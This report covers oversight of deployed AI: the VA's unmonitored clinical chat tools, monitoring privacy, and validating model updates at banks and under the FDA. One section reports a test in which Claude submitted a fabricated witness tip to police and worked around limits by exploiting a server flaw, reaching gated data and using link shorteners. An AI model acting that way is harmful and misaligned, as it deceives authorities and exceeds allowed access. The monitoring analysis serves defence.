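The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a health system for veterans. It gives staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Without one, it could not detect patterns of error or use them to make the tools safer.

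The final report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. The inspectors got a rough idea from an application where staff shared prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the proportions may not match actual use, but they show that clinical use was not rare.

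The VA already had a specialised tool, Ambient AI Scribe, that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as high-impact, which required testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. It did not class the chat tools that way, although most of the shared clinical prompts were for similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because the chat tools, unlike search engines, write new text that can go into a patient's record.

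The inspectors also searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. If a tool left an allergy out of a summary and a doctor prescribed the wrong drug, the hospital might report a medication error, and nobody would connect it with the summary.

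The inspectors cited a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation. Of those hallucinations, 44% were serious enough that they might affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Those figures don't measure the VA's tools, but they make it hard to believe that the tools make no errors just because nobody has reported any.

Some VA leaders had deliberately avoided central controls. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and federal policy did tell agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. Clinicians are well placed to check notes about their own patients, but they can't see that colleagues at other hospitals have corrected the same mistake. Pattern detection therefore has to happen centrally, even if clinicians check the individual notes.

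The VA's health leadership agreed to two of the inspectors' three recommendations and accepted in principle the third, on defining permitted clinical uses. It set April 2027 as the target for all three. The patient safety centre also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. That will help only when staff realise that AI played a part, so labelling the records themselves would be more useful.

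### A false tip to the police

Anthropic had records of what its models had done, but it took more than two months to notice the following action. In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

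Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip in its test logs to 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found that their website's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, had kept the tip from investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

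Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test's instructions forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms. A monitor that looked only for purchases and logins would have missed the false tip, and so would one that looked for abusive language, because the message was polite.

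Software with a simpler rule would have caught it by holding every form the model tried to submit to an outside website until a person approved it. Many of these forms would have been harmless newsletter sign-ups, but such delays matter less in a test than they do to a paying customer. Monitoring for agents should therefore cover the actions they take and who receives them, as well as the text they write.

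The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the actions much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It describes most of the actions as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task.

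Monitors can look for that pattern even when nobody can list the possible actions. They can flag an agent for a closer look if it tries another way to get the same result after a system refuses a request, an access check fails or a tool reaches its limit. Some of these attempts will be legitimate, such as trying another supplier when one is out of stock, so this signal also needs a second check.

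Anthropic has changed its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Turning off access is the more dependable measure for now, but it makes the tests less like real use.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

Most of these methods require a person or software to read users' messages. Users tell chat systems about their health, debts and relationships, and bank staff paste in customers' details. Rao and colleagues list several ways monitoring can expose this information. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Even if a log identifies a user only by a code, the times and details of the activity can reveal who the user is. Automatic detectors of personal information also missed most of the sensitive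 content in sexually explicit stories that users wrote with chatbots.

Clio's safeguards reduce the exposure, but each has a weakness. A model may fail to remove a detail it should, and the model that grades the summaries may miss it. Requiring at least 50 conversations in a cluster protects someone only if the other conversations come from different people. An attacker with many accounts could get a target's conversation into a reportable cluster by submitting near-copies of what they expect the target to have written. *CLIOPATRA* examines how attackers could extract private information from such systems. A bank should therefore keep cluster summaries confidential and not publish them as anonymous.

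Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on a trade-off between privacy and granularity. This trade-off affects small organisations most. For a service with ten million conversations a day, a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster hides only uses below 0.0005% of the day's traffic. For the bank, with 40,000 conversations a month, the same minimum hides any use below 0.125% of the month's traffic. If 30 conversations a month concern declining loans, the bank won't see that cluster. It could lower the minimum, analyse a longer period, or search specifically for lending.

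Tiered review can protect privacy as well as save time. With the monitor alone, people read about 10,000 harmless interactions a day. Adding the second check reduces that to 200. Software still reads all one million interactions, and some users will object to that, but it is less intrusive than a stranger or a manager reading them. An employer should also keep the logs away from line managers, or staff may move to personal accounts.

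Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days, so a rule that deleted logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. But those logs came from automated tests, so keeping them did not reduce users' privacy. For real conversations, an organisation could delete the text early and keep a record of the agent's actions. It could then still find a tip sent to the police, but not a wrong answer about a drug.

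## When does a change to the underlying model require new validation?

Test results and monitoring records describe the version of a system that produced them. When a supplier replaces the underlying model, the organisation using the system has to decide how much of that evidence still applies. SR 26-2, bank guidance from the FDIC and other agencies, says that the timing of validation varies with factors including the frequency and scope of model changes, but it doesn't say how large a change must be to require new validation.

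### What can change, and what the deployer can see

The bank's policy assistant, which runs on a rented language model, can start giving different answers even if nobody at the bank rewrites the application:

| What changes | Example | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's model | A new version replaces the old one | A version name at best, not what changed inside |
| Provider's serving systems | A fault sends requests to the wrong servers | Odd answers |
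| Provider's safety filters | A stricter filter blocks questions about sanctions | More refusals, but not the rule behind them |
| Instructions | A manager adds "keep answers short" | The exact edit, if the bank logs it |
| Retrieved documents | Compliance staff upload a new gifts policy | The old and new documents |
| Tools | A supplier changes how its search tool ranks passages | The passages returned, but perhaps not the reason |
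| Users | Staff from a newly acquired bank start using it | New kinds of request in the logs |

The changes in the first three rows cause the most trouble. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) explains that providers can update a model, its safety policies and its serving systems while customers keep using the same connection.

The best-known early evidence comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who compared versions of ChatGPT's models. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The June version had started putting extra formatting marks around its code, so the drop was poor evidence that the model had become worse at programming. But the change would still have broken any software that ran the code automatically.

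Faults in the systems that serve a model can have similar effects. Chishti and colleagues cite three bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests meant for Claude Sonnet 4, and another inserted stray characters into answers. In their own small trial, the database function that Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed every test, but the one it wrote the next day failed a test. They suspect an unannounced change, but the same model can give different answers to the same request, so one failure doesn't show that anything changed.

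### Thirty new failures behind an unchanged average

Suppose the provider announces a new version, and the bank runs both versions on the same 1,000 test cases. Each passes 950, so the average has not changed. The paired results show more:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

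The new version fixes 30 cases and breaks 30 others, so 60% of its failures are new. Staff may have learned to work around the old failures, but they will not expect the new ones.

A standard significance test for paired results, McNemar's test, would not raise an alarm. It compares the number of cases that got worse, $b$, with the number that got better, $c$:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-30)^2}{60} = 0$$

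This tests whether the average has changed, and it hasn't, but somebody still has to read the 30 new failures. Suppose 12 of them concern suppliers bidding for contracts, and the old version passed all 40 test cases of that kind. The pass rate for those cases would have fallen from 100% to 70%.

The bank also has to rule out chance. The results in the table are exactly what it should expect if 875 cases always pass and the other 125 pass 60% of the time under either version (125 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 30 flips each way). Running the old version twice would reveal this, because the two runs would differ just as often. The bank then needs to repeat the cases several times with both versions to find any that really got worse.

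Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 benchmark questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions got reliably worse.

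Single runs were a poor way to identify the reliable regressions. Across all nine comparisons, they showed 175 changes from right to wrong, of which only 87 were reliable regressions, and they missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions. The rates may be lower in ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to improve or get worse.

Whether an update counts as a regression can also depend on the marking scheme. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marker ignored small differences in format. An employee reading the answer might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

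#### Requirements nobody wrote down

A test suite covers the requirements that its writers thought of. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates to the older models GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance on a requirement was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% if the prompt did not state that requirement. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. The problem is likely to be worst for a general assistant, because its users want many things that neither they nor the bank has written down.

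There is also no reliable shortcut for choosing which cases to retest. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better for harder mathematics and code.

### Managing an update

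The bank can first ask the provider to keep it on a fixed version of the model, which engineers call pinning. This gives the bank time to test a replacement, but only until the provider retires the old version and customers have to switch or lose access. The filters and serving systems around a pinned model may still change.

Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the bank will get about 18 a year. Investigating only after two alarms in a row would cut that to about one, provided false alarms are independent from night to night, but would delay the response to a real fault by a day.

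Before adopting a new version, the bank reruns its full test suite. Chishti and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by risk and blocking the update if any group misses its own pass mark. For a programming assistant, they might require over 95% of database code to pass its tests, every structured output to have the right format, and no security violations. A separate pass mark for bidding suppliers would have stopped the update in the example. They acknowledge setting their thresholds by intuition. Nobody yet knows how to show that such a suite covers enough.

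If a model judge grades the tests, the bank should not update the judge at the same time as the underlying model, because it would not know whether the answers or the grading had changed. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced a regression rate of 2.3% with one grading prompt, but another prompt produced much higher rates for nearly all model families.

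Running both versions in parallel extends the comparison to uses missing from the test suite. The bank sends real requests to both versions but shows staff only the old version's answers, and reviewers read a sample of the pairs that differ in substance. The comparison works best for single replies. In a longer conversation, the employee's next message responds to the old version, so reviewers can't see how the conversation would have gone with the new one. If the system is an agent, the new version must also be prevented from acting during the comparison. Otherwise, both versions of the purchasing agent would order the same chairs.

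Gradual release then exposes a few users to the new version's answers or actions. If the company gives the new version 5% of its 400 daily purchasing requests, it will collect 300 orders in 15 days. If none contains a serious error, that is enough to bound the serious error rate below 1%. The company also needs to keep the old version available in case it has to switch back.

#### How much to test again

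Some evidence still applies after the model changes. Ordinary software enforces the refund agent's $50 limit, so the limit still holds, and the bank only needs to confirm that the new version has no other route to the payment system. The evidence about what the agent tells customers came from the old model's behaviour, so the bank has to collect new evidence.

A reasonable policy would require a paired regression test for every new model version, however small the provider says the change is. Full validation should follow if an important group of cases fails, or if the change adds a use, a tool or a permission. For a high-consequence system such as the symptom assistant, a new model generation should also require new tests with real users, because better benchmark scores did not predict how well people did with a model's help.

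### Can a regulator approve changes in advance?

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely the same, and generally requires another submission for later changes. An exception is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. EU law has a similar exception for changes the provider planned for in its first assessment, which do not count as substantial modifications.

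The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress authorised them. The current guidance for AI software is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The National Law Review lists three components, which a company that sells a chest X-ray tool might write like this:

1. *Planned modifications.* The company will retrain the tool on images from two new makes of scanner.
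2. *Modification protocol.* It will test the retrained tool on 2,000 images kept out of training, and release it only if it finds at least 94% of abnormalities with each make of scanner, old and new.
3. *Impact assessment.* Retraining might make the tool worse on the old scanners, which is why the test includes them.

According to Mondaq, the company must carry out the changes exactly as planned. If the retrained tool finds 93% of abnormalities, the company cannot release it under the plan.

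The symptom assistant's maker would struggle with the first component. It can't describe next year's language model, because another company will build it and may not disclose what changed. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper on generative devices recognises that such changes may be hard to specify fully in advance. Lenz adds that the existing quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative device's performance may drift even when its design hasn't changed.

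The plan could specify the test that a new model must pass instead of describing the change itself. The maker would promise to adopt a new model only if the whole device again met the pass marks from its first review. The FDA is considering using the original assessment as a baseline in this way. The law firm WSGR says that benchmarking could be repeated when the underlying model changes, as well as on a fixed schedule.

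This could work for a routine update if the maker can keep using the old version until the new one passes. If the provider updates the model silently, patients get the new version before anyone has tested it, and the plan fails regardless of its pass marks. The FDA would also rely more heavily on the benchmark, which would have to detect harms from a model nobody had seen when the benchmark was written. If a change lets the assistant do something new, such as order prescriptions, the old pass marks would be irrelevant and the maker should have to file a new submission.

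The FDA has not decided which changes should need its authorisation. Arnold & Porter describes a range of options, from manufacturers using their quality systems to record a change to manufacturers getting FDA authorisation before they make it.

### A master file for the foundation model

The FDA is also asking whether model developers should be able to give it confidential information directly, in a Foundation Model Device Master File based on an existing programme. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares the idea to how the FDA handles drug ingredients (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A gel capsule manufacturer may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess their drugs.

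A developer's file could cover the model's architecture, training data sources, supported uses, known failures, safety guardrails, and results on health benchmarks and for different patient groups. It could also cover the developer's commitments about updates and whether audit logs are available. With the developer's permission, the symptom assistant's maker could refer to the file in its own application without reading it.

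Filing would not amount to approval of the model, because the file would describe a component and the FDA judges a finished device for a particular use. The same model might be safe for drafting appointment reminders but dangerous for advising on chest pain. WSGR adds that the model's benchmark results are unlikely to show that a device built on it is competent.

The file would be voluntary, and Innolitics quotes the FDA's concern that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks some developers would take part to attract device makers as customers. But the next update can make a file outdated, and information given to the FDA in confidence does not help a device maker decide whether to adopt a new version, so the device maker still needs notice and time to test.

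### Vendor models at banks

Banks face the same lack of access, and have no master file to make up for it. In SR 26-2, the FDIC and the other agencies accept that a vendor may withhold a product's code, data or methodology, but say that "the principles of model risk management remain applicable". The bank, or an outside party it hires, should validate the product. The bank should also understand the product's design, development data and performance. It should keep checking that the product remains accurate and fit for purpose, and document any customisation.

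That guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but a bank could sensibly apply the same approach to its policy assistant, relying mostly on graded samples of the assistant's answers.

Under both approaches, the company that builds a product from the model or uses it stays responsible for the result. The FDA's proposal would at least let a regulator see information that the device maker can't. But device makers need the FDA's permission before they sell, whereas a bank decides for itself whether its evidence on a vendor model is good enough.

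### Who should do the work, and what can a contract secure?

Vaidya reported that healthcare providers want developers to carry most of the burden. The device industry group MDMA told the FDA that locked models, which do not change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale, according to MedTech Dive.

MDMA's argument is weaker for a device built on an outside provider's model, because the provider can change the model even if the device maker locks its own software. Even a fully locked device can be used on new kinds of patients.

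No single party can do all the checking, so it makes sense to divide the work by who is able to do it. The model's provider knows when it is about to change something, so it should give notice and keep the old version running. It should also disclose the regressions it finds, so that customers don't have to discover general faults it already knows about. The company that builds the application can run paired tests on the finished product. The hospital or bank that uses the application should check local performance and report failures, because it knows its own users and sees the outcomes, and a provider with thousands of customers cannot test the model against each one's gifts policy.

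Contracts can secure part of this. Hall Render advises companies to review their terms on transparency, versions, audit rights, notice of updates, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans. The most valuable term is probably a period when both versions are available. Suppose the symptom assistant handles 200 emergencies a week and its maker sends 5% of the traffic to a new version. Collecting 300 emergencies would take 30 weeks, so 30 days' notice would be far too short. The maker would need a longer overlap, a larger share of traffic with nurses checking the advice, or a separate study.

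A contract cannot make a provider announce a fault it hasn't noticed, and no provider can credibly promise that a new model will behave the same on every request. Requiring long notice before a change can also be dangerous. If attackers find a way past a safety filter, the provider should fix it that day and tell customers afterwards, even though the fix may block some legitimate questions. Small customers may have too little bargaining power to get special terms. A contract can make the provider compensate the bank for a loss, but the bank still has to answer to its supervisor for using a model it had not tested.
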